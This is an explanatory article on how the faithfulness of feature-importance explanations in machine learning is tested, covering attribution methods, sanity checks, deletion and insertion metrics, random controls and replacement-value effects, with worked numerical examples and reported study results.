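# Testing whether feature-importance explanations are faithful: deletion, retraining and human evaluation

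## What is a faithful importance explanation, and why must it be tested?

An importance explanation describes what a machine-learning model's behaviour depended on. If a classifier labels a photograph "horse", the explanation might be a heat map over the pixels that produced the label. If a model scores a loan application, it might be a ranked list of the applicant's details. Researchers build such explanations because a neural network computes its output from a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell the reasons for an output just by looking at them.

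An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model's behaviour depends on. Many papers call this fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes people who need faithful explanations: a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer tracing the source of an error, and a US lender, who must by law tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. A developer who relies on an unfaithful explanation may fix the wrong thing.

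### Claims about features and claims about moments

Most importance explanations concern a single output and have the form "these features drove this output". The usual format is an attribution, a list with one score per input feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of the features. When the features are pixels, the scores form an image called a saliency map.

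For a system that acts over time, an explanation can also claim that certain states decided an episode. In Pong, an early video game, two paddles bat a ball across a screen. For a program that plays it, the state is the situation at one instant, including where the ball and paddles are and which way the ball is moving. The actions are up, down and stay. The policy, nowadays usually a neural network, is the rule by which the program chooses an action in each state. An episode is one game, and its return is the total reward the program collects, here the points it wins minus the points it loses. Almost any paddle movement will do while the ball is flying towards the opponent, but when the ball is close to the program's own edge, a wrong movement loses a point. A state like this, where the choice of action strongly affects the return, is called a critical state.

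Both claims can apply to the same player. A saliency map of one frame might correctly mark the ball as the reason the player moved up, but even a complete set of such maps for the whole game would not show which movements mattered to the final score.

### How attributions are made

The simplest method uses the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranks pixels by the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, that is, by how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

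Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with a one-variable function: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is the whole reason the output went from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

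$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For images, the reference input is typically a black picture.

Occlusion measures importance without computing derivatives. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a version in which the experimenter covers one part of the image after another with a grey square and records the classifier's output. If the output drops, the covered region mattered.

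Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replace the single square with many random masks, each of which dims a different scatter of regions. A pixel's importance is the average score the model gives to images in which that pixel stayed visible. With $N$ masks $M_1, \ldots, M_N$ and an image $I$, the estimate for pixel $\lambda$ is

$$\text{importance}(\lambda) \approx \frac{\sum_{k} M_k(\lambda)\, f(M_k \odot I)}{p\,N}$$

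where $f$ is the model's score, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $p$ is the average mask value at a pixel (0 is blacked out, 1 is fully visible). The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, never its weights.

These recipes can disagree, and sometimes no fact can settle which is right. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3 with a reference value of 0 for each, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", even though the function here is fully known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by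 Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

### The watermark: when the right map looks wrong

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical technique. Both were very accurate on horses. The researchers then drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score.

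For some horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector map highlighted a source tag, a small text watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed until then. Two edits confirmed that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened that classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

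Suppose someone who didn't know about the tag had to choose between two heat maps for the Fisher-vector classifier, one over the horse and one over the corner. The horse map would look right and the corner map would look like a bug in the explanation software, even though only the corner map is accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. The horse map is plausible in this sense. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Researchers commonly measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with ones people drew, or by asking people directly. Petsiuk and colleagues object to using comparisons with human annotations to test whether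 an explanation is correct. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a faithful map will mark the road, but a score that counts only pixels inside a human-drawn box around the car will penalise the map for doing so.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider the worst case to be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. More recent classifiers also rely on shortcuts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a widely used pretrained network, uses watermarks in Chinese characters to predict the class "carton".

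### Why there is no answer key

We cannot test an explanation by comparing it with the truth about what the model used, because anyone who had that truth in usable form would not need the explanation. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the "paradox of explanation evaluation". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges who cannot see how a model works also cannot judge whether its explanations are faithful, and end up judging whether they are plausible.

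An importance explanation is a short summary of a model. In principle, the model's weights contain everything about it, but there is no agreed short summary to check the explanation against. Any summary loses something, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for a strictly faithful method is futile. They want degrees of faithfulness instead, possibly different ones for different models, tasks and regions of the input space.

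Comparing an explanation with an expert's annotation tests the model and the explanation together, as Covert and Lee (2022) point out in *Evaluating XAI*, a set of university lecture slides. If a heat map poorly matches a radiologist's outline of a tumour, the map may be wrong, or the map may be right and the model may rely on something other than the tumour. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into a wider version of this problem. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from a side effect of altering the input, so they turned to mathematical axioms.

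Researchers can get partial ground truth for testing explanations by planting a shortcut in the training data. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports on horse-and-zebra classifiers whose training images carried watermarks in varying proportions. The most extreme classifier called every watermarked image a zebra and every clean image a horse, which gave it perfect accuracy on the watermarked test set and 50% on the clean one. For that model, we know what a faithful map should mark. But few models in practical use are so simple, and a planted shortcut provides ground truth only if the model learns to use it.

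### The sanity checks of 2018

We can rule out some explanations even when we don't know the correct one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that explains a trained network should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. They tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, randomising its weights in 17 steps from the output end back towards the input. At each step they redrew the maps and measured how closely they resembled the originals. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

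The plain gradient map differed between a working classifier and a random one, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarser map taken from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map for both classifiers. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

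With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, lost their relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An analyst who looked only at the shape of the map could easily have missed this change.

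In a second check, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than guessing on new images. On an image of the digit 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output closely resembles some saliency maps. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input produce this resemblance because the product is zero wherever the input pixels are zero, as they are around a handwritten digit. The digit's shape therefore appears whatever the gradient is. Similarly, a viewer who sees the outline of a bird takes it for the network's evidence, even though the outline comes from the photograph. A convincing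 picture is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a useless method can produce one too.

The checks have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents purpose-built tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well under a modified version of the test, so the 2018 failures depend partly on the task. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that ignored the photograph and displayed the model's weights as coloured dots would pass, because its output would change completely when the weights were randomised, but it would not explain the model's prediction.

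In a more recent watermark experiment, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks from the first condition did use the watermark, as their score on a standard measure of discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. Whether the test image contained a watermark accounted for over 45% of the variance in the importance assigned to the watermarked area, while the training condition accounted for at most 3%.

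Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that visually striking structure drives attributions far more than what the model learned does. Two points weaken the result a little. They used absolute scores, which discard the signs, and the signs were the part of integrated gradients that responded to randomisation in 2018. Also, a watermark may affect the output of a network that never saw one in training, in which case a map that marks it is not wrong about the output. Even so, we cannot infer that a model learned a shortcut just because the map marks the watermark, and in the horse case the evidence for a shortcut comes from the cutting and pasting.

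### Three ways to test

Cutting and pasting is one of many tests that keep the model fixed and alter the input to check whether the model's output depends on what the explanation highlighted. Other tests remove the highlighted features from the data and train a new model, as in ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), or train a new policy on the states that an explanation picked out. These tests measure how much useful information a new model can learn from the highlighted material, but the original model may not have used that information. User studies test whether explanations convince people or help them with a task.

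Deletion, retraining and human evaluation could easily give different answers for the Fisher-vector horse classifier. Cutting the tag out of a picture lowers the classifier's confidence. If the tags were erased from every picture and the classifier retrained, it would probably learn to recognise horses, riders and hurdles instead, with little loss of accuracy, which would make the tag look unimportant. Most people, if asked which part of the picture the classifier used, would point to the horse.

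## How does a deletion test score an explanation?

A deletion test checks an explanation's whole ranking of features, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a claim about a single region when they cut the source tag out of horse pictures. The tester removes features in order of claimed importance and records how fast the unchanged model's output falls. If the ranking is good, the first few removals should cause most of the drop.

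The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Remove the top feature, or the top few, by overwriting them with a replacement value such as black.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its score for the class it originally predicted, even if it now prefers another class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping the earlier removals in place, until nothing is left or a preset share of the input has gone.
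5. Plot the score against the fraction removed, and reduce the curve to one number.

### One curve, two summaries

For example, a model might give a score of 0.90 to an input with three features, A, B and C. One explanation ranks the features A, B, C from most to least important, and another ranks them C, B, A.

| Features removed | Score, removing A, B, C | Score, removing C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
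| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Petsiuk and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. Write $s$ for the model's score and $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ of $L$ equal removals. If straight lines join the points, then

$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{s(x^{(k-1)}) + s(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

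A low deletion AUC is good. The first ranking gets (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15)/3 = 0.40, and the second gets (0.875 + 0.725 + 0.35)/3 = 0.65.

An earlier summary comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Their area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the original score:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)})\right] \right\rangle$$

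The angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. A high AOPC is good. The first ranking gets (0 + 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80)/4 = 0.475, and the second gets (0 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.80)/4 = 0.2875.

The first ranking does better on both measures. They must agree here because the deletion runs until nothing is left. All rankings of an input then have the same starting score and the same final score, so only the scores in between can differ. Lowering those scores reduces the AUC and raises the AOPC. If the test stops early, the final score also varies between rankings, and the two measures can occasionally disagree.

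### What to remove and what to put in its place

Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9×9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, with random colour values. They assumed that a region is highly relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the important regions. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance in the random fill. With 5,040 images per dataset, this required about five million runs of the classifier for each method on each dataset.

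Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero until the whole image is blank. They decided against blurring because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the score barely changes. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop sooner, using only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

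Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred image as common replacements for removed features, and they want researchers to report which one was used. The choice affects the result, partly because a replacement can produce inputs unlike any in the training data (a distribution shift), which may lower the score by itself. Two deletion scores are comparable only if both tests remove pieces of the same size, use the same replacement value and stop at the same point.

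### Insertion

An insertion test starts from an empty input, adds features in order of claimed importance and records how fast the score recovers. A high insertion AUC is good.

In the example, adding inputs in the order of the first ranking raises the model's output from 0.10 for the empty input to 0.60 with A, 0.85 with A and B, and 0.90 with all three. The insertion AUC is 0.65 for this ranking and 0.40 for the second. These are the two deletion AUCs swapped, because adding A, B and C in turn produces the same inputs as removing C, B and A, in the opposite order. As long as both tests use the same replacement value, the insertion AUC of a ranking equals the deletion AUC of its reverse.

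In practice the replacement values often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image because, on a plain canvas, the outline of the inserted region could itself look like an object. An oval patch, for example, might make the classifier output "balloon".

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" reports results for ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network. Its own method, RISE, gets a deletion AUC of 0.108 and an insertion AUC of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 and 0.662 for sliding-window occlusion. RISE scores best on both measures, though the gaps in deletion are small.

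Some researchers trust deletion more than insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from an artificial one. It also reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, since a spread-out map adds useful secondary information early. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) prefers deletion for a similar reason. Both papers introduce attribution methods that compare less well with RISE on insertion than on deletion, so preferring deletion favours their own methods. The argument is also strongest for the first few removals, because once most of the image is gone, deletion gives the model artificial images too.

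### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Explanations of text models often pick out a set of words without ranking them. Researchers call such a set a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, propose two scores for a rationale $R$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

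A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because by itself it supports the prediction almost as well as the whole text does. Sufficiency can be negative if the omitted words were counting against the prediction.

The two scores measure different things. Suppose a film review contains the word "terrible" twice, and either occurrence is enough for the model to call the review negative. A rationale containing only one "terrible" will have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves the other "terrible" in the review.

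A researcher can score an attribution in this way by taking its $k$ highest-scoring words as the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then one step of a deletion test, and sufficiency is one step of an insertion test. With $k = 1$ in the three-feature example, the rationale under the first ranking is A, which has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.30. Under the second ranking it is C, which has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.70.

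Both scores depend on the length of the rationale. A rationale that contains the entire text has a sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness, but it explains nothing. Comparing scores therefore makes sense only for rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues offer the two scores as a starting point and say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

### Infidelity

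All the tests so far use only the order of the features or the choice of a set. Multiplying every number in an attribution by ten would change none of the results above. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. They alter the input by a random amount $I$, use the attribution $\phi$ to predict how much the score will fall, and compare that with the actual fall:

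$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \left[s(x) - s(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

$I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact.

In the example, a feature has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The random alteration removes A, A and B, or all three features, with equal probability. The actual drops are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80, respectively. An attribution of 0.40 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.10 to C predicts these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Doubling all three values leaves the ranking and the deletion AUC unchanged, but the predicted drops become 0.80, 1.40 and 1.60, and the infidelity rises to 0.43.

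The result depends on which alterations the tester chooses. If the three alterations are instead removing C, removing C and B, and removing all three features, the original attribution predicts drops of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80. The actual drops are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, so its infidelity is no longer 0. No single set of attributions can be exact in both cases, because the features interact. Removing A causes a drop of 0.40 when B and C are still present and 0.50 when they are already gone.

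Yeh and colleagues show that the choice of alterations partly determines which attribution scores best. If the alterations are tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If each alteration sets one feature to zero, occlusion does. If the alterations remove sets of features with a particular weighting, the Shapley value does.

Two measures that need less computation fall between infidelity and the ranking tests. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes both. The first is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when each feature is removed on its own. The second, monotonicity, checks whether the effects of features follow the claimed order as the tester adds them one at a time. Higher scores are better on both. Liu and colleagues recommend the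 correlation when features are largely unrelated and monotonicity when they are correlated. They consider infidelity better suited to models in which features interact strongly, because it can alter several features at once.

### Why a random control is needed

A deletion AUC of 0.40 is hard to interpret by itself. Removing features in any order eventually ruins the input, so even a worthless ranking usually produces a falling curve. A random control is the same test run on a random ranking, and a useful explanation has to score better than this control.

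In the three-feature example, suppose the model also gives 0.65 when only B is missing and 0.20 when only B is present. The control, the average deletion AUC over all six possible orders, is then 0.50. The first ranking is 0.10 better than this random baseline, and the second is 0.15 worse.

Samek and colleagues plotted all their AOPC values relative to a random removal order. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored highest on each of their three datasets. Its lead over random was much larger on ImageNet than on the two datasets of scenes. They attributed this difference to clutter, because a busy scene has evidence almost everywhere and random removals therefore remove some of it too.

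Gradient maps did worse than random on one scene dataset, SUN397, but beat random on the other, MIT Places, at least for the first removals. Both tests used the same classifier, which was trained on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues think the gradients were unreliable on SUN397 because its pictures differed from the classifier's training data.

Insertion tests can produce similarly surprising results. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* reports insertion scores on 2,000 ImageNet images in four settings. In the first, a random ranking scored 0.233, the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.194, occlusion scored 0.154 and RISE scored 0.546. The gradient method and occlusion each scored below random in three of the four settings. Without the random control, a reader could easily have taken 0.194 for a modest success. Scores below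 random are no evidence of faithfulness, though we can't tell from the control whether the maps or the test is at fault.

A fair control deletes pieces of the same size and shape as those the explanation marks. Yeh and colleagues note that deleting scattered pixels removes very little information, because the surrounding pixels contain much the same information. A saliency map that marks one compact region could therefore score better than scattered random pixels just because the region is compact.

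### Why starting confidence matters

Suppose all the scores for a second input are half those for the first, so the good ranking produces 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Its deletion AUC is then 0.20 instead of 0.40, which makes the explanation look far more faithful. Even the bad ranking, with an AUC of 0.325 on this input, looks better than the good ranking on the first. AOPC is biased in the opposite direction, because a score that starts low has less room to fall. The good ranking's AOPC is 0.475 on the first input but 0.2375 on the second.

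The results that Petsiuk and colleagues report for two networks may show a trace of this. Insertion scores are better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, but all four methods they tested have lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG16. They describe the scores as better for ResNet50 and say this makes sense because it is the better classifier, which fits only the insertion scores. Both sets of results would fit if VGG16 were simply less confident, because its deletion and insertion scores would then both tend to be lower.

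Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured the effect directly. He used a fixed pedestrian detector, YOLOv8s, and 300 detected pedestrians from each of two driving-video collections, PIE and JAAD. The maps came from D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains that a deletion test for a detector tracks how closely the detector's output on the altered image matches the original detection, instead of tracking a class probability.

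Florez-Zela sorted the detections into three equal groups by confidence. In PIE, the average deletion AUC was 0.083 for the least confident group and 0.200 for the most confident one. The corresponding averages in JAAD were 0.039 and 0.161. Higher scores are meant to indicate less faithful explanations, but the most confident detections may not have the least faithful ones, because the deletion AUC also correlated strongly with the detection's strength before any pixels were removed (0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE, where 1 would mean identical rankings). This is partly because a curve that starts near zero usually has little area under it.

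Dividing each curve by its starting score fixes this in the made-up example, where the good ranking then gets 0.44 on both inputs, but the normalised score is unstable when detections are weak. If the starting score is 0.02 and a removal raises it to 0.03, the normalised curve jumps to 1.5. Florez-Zela found this instability in his data and used the normalised score only as a secondary check.

His main remedy was to sort detections into five bands by starting strength and compare the two collections within each band. In the three middle bands, PIE still had a higher AUC than JAAD, by 0.034 to 0.048, so PIE's maps seem somewhat less faithful for reasons other than starting strength. The two outer bands showed no clear difference. He warns that starting strength is an imperfect stand-in for how hard a pedestrian is to see, so the gap could have other causes, such as occlusion or lighting.

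Comparing two explanation methods on the same inputs avoids most of this problem, because both curves start from the same score. On the same 600 detections, D-RISE averaged 0.112 and EigenCAM, whose map does not depend on the object being explained, averaged 0.350.

### A deletion test on a vision-language model

Deletion and insertion are still used on newer kinds of model. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, applied them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which writes a response to an image and a prompt. Their saliency map adds up each image patch's direct contribution to the score of each word in the response. It ignores indirect contributions, and they concede that slower methods may be more faithful. They wanted a fast method because they later used the maps as a training signal.

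They sampled 1,000 images from each of three datasets. There is no single class probability to track when a model writes whole sentences, so they used the average log-probability that the model gives to its own original response. They rescaled it so that the original image scores 100 and a blank image scores 0, and reported the values after altering 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, without computing an area. These are the results on one dataset, COCO Caption, for the new map and two of its strongest competitors:

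| Method | Deletion 5% | Deletion 15% | Deletion 30% | Insertion 5% | Insertion 15% | Insertion 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New map | 70.96 | 59.45 | 50.34 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 45.22 |
| ATTN-LRP | 76.42 | 64.22 | 52.92 | −0.06 | 12.10 | 45.67 |
| TAM | 83.91 | 79.33 | 73.29 | 0.02 | 23.54 | 45.24 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Across the three datasets, the new map had the best score in eight of the nine deletion comparisons but only three of the nine insertion comparisons. Gong and colleagues' claim that their map is comparable to or better than earlier ones is fair, but its advantage is mostly in deletion.

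Some insertion scores are negative, meaning the response became less likely than it was with a blank image. On the OpenPSG dataset, ATTN-LRP ranked last among the methods after 5% of the pixels had been added, with a score of −11.77, but first after 30%, with 39.66.

The rescaling sets the original image's score to 100, which accounts for differences in starting confidence, but the comparison has no random control. Deleting the top 5% of pixels on COCO Caption lowered the model's score by 29 points, and we don't know how much deleting 5% at random would have lowered it.

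## Does a falling score prove that the deleted features mattered?

If a tester covers a horse's head with a black rectangle and the classifier's score for "horse" falls, the classifier may have depended on the head, or it may just behave erratically on a picture so unlike its training data. Photo collections contain very few such pictures, and training leaves a model's outputs largely uncontrolled on inputs unlike those in the training set. Cai and colleagues call this mismatch, known as distribution shift, a major concern for tests that alter inputs without retraining the model.

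Comparing the result with a random control, such as covering a rectangle of sky of the same size, does not fully rule out the possibility that the score fell because the picture looked strange. Two patches of equal size can differ in how strange they make the picture. A black square, for example, barely shows on a night sky but stands out on a white horse.

### How the replacement value changes the result

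The value that replaces a deleted feature can itself be evidence for a class. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. If a tester deletes a black cat's fur by setting its pixels to zero, the fur area is still black, so the evidence for "black cat" remains and may even grow. The "black cat" score might then rise, and a map that correctly marked the fur as important would do badly on the test. White patches would cause the opposite error, because they would add evidence for "white cat" and make the "black cat" score fall too fast.

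Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of what replaces deleted parts of an image. They tested a model that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and was right on 57% of the 116 test samples. The model is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them in a step called attention. The researchers removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with black, white or the scan's own minimum value. The black and white values were outside the range found in any test scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the network from reading the removed patches, so they need no replacement.

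These are the deletion AUCs (lower is better) for a random ranking and three of the explanation methods. Gradient Attention Rollout traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
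| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM clearly beats a random ranking with attention masking, but not with black patches. Black patches ruin the prediction almost wherever they are placed, so a random ranking does about as well as Grad-CAM. The random ranking does much worse with attention masking, while Grad-CAM's AUC is nearly the same with either method, so a tester who looked only at Grad-CAM's AUC would miss the effect of the replacement.

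In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the replacement mostly changes how far the methods are ahead of random. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in all four columns, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and HiResCAM comes last among the explanation methods each time. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement.

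Other choices also affected the scores. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM tie on the full curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117). Grad-CAM explains the score of one particular class, whereas a plain attention map has no target class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion AUC worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the last layer's attention map (0.407). Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from being given a class to explain. Poolpol and colleagues say that patch size and the choice of scoring the predicted or the true class can also affect results, but they did not vary either.

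### Deleting words or swapping them

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a similar comparison on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks with 500 examples each. They tested two kinds of explanation, one based on attention weights and one on gradients. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the explanation ranked highest. They then either deleted the other tokens or used "retrieval infill", which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that reveal the answer.

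They measured how much of the prediction survives when only the rationale $r$ remains:

$$\text{retention}(r) = \frac{s(r \text{ alone}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(x) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

A value of 1 means that the rationale supports the prediction as well as the whole text does. The calculation was then repeated for 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the rationale. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so chance would give 50%.

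In one illustration, a model gives the text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and gives an empty text 0.50. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves a score of 0.72, so the rationale retains 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the original score's rise above the empty text. It also beats 46 of the 50 random sets (92%). When infill replaces the other words instead, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the same model gives it 0.61. Retention for the same rationale falls to 39%, and its win rate falls to 68%.

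The largest gap in the real data came from Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, on e-SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention explanation had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, a difference of 44 percentage points. A researcher would call the explanation faithful based on deletion but worse than chance based on infill.

That gap is an outlier. The next largest among the 28 attention comparisons was 23 points, and on the three short-text tasks the median difference was only 1.7 points in favour of deletion. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and changing the removal method moved 5 of the 28 comparisons across that threshold. On long film reviews, infill gave a higher win rate than deletion for four of the seven models. The researchers suspect that deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it more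 than swapping the words does.

Comparison with random sets also revealed many poor explanations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were gradient explanations. Some win rates, such as 49.6%, were close enough to 50% that chance could explain them, but other combinations clearly failed. On several film-review sentences, the gradient explanation for Llama 3.1 picked the word "a" over the adjectives and lost to every random set.

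A placeholder for unknown words did more damage than either of the two main replacements. In a smaller test with 100 examples, GPT-2's attention explanation had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% with the placeholder. A researcher who had used only the placeholder would have concluded that the explanation was poor, but Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low rate to the placeholder, which produces degenerate output in this kind of model. They left it out of the main study.

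Basu and Chakraborty also compared their win rate with raw ERASER scores for steps in the written reasoning of larger models. In 49 of the 53 cases where the two measures disagreed, the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not. For one model on a question-answering task, removing the marked steps produced a comprehensiveness of 0.95, close to the maximum, but the marked steps beat random ones only 19% of the time. Comprehensiveness was high because removing almost any of the reasoning lowers the model's score for its answer.

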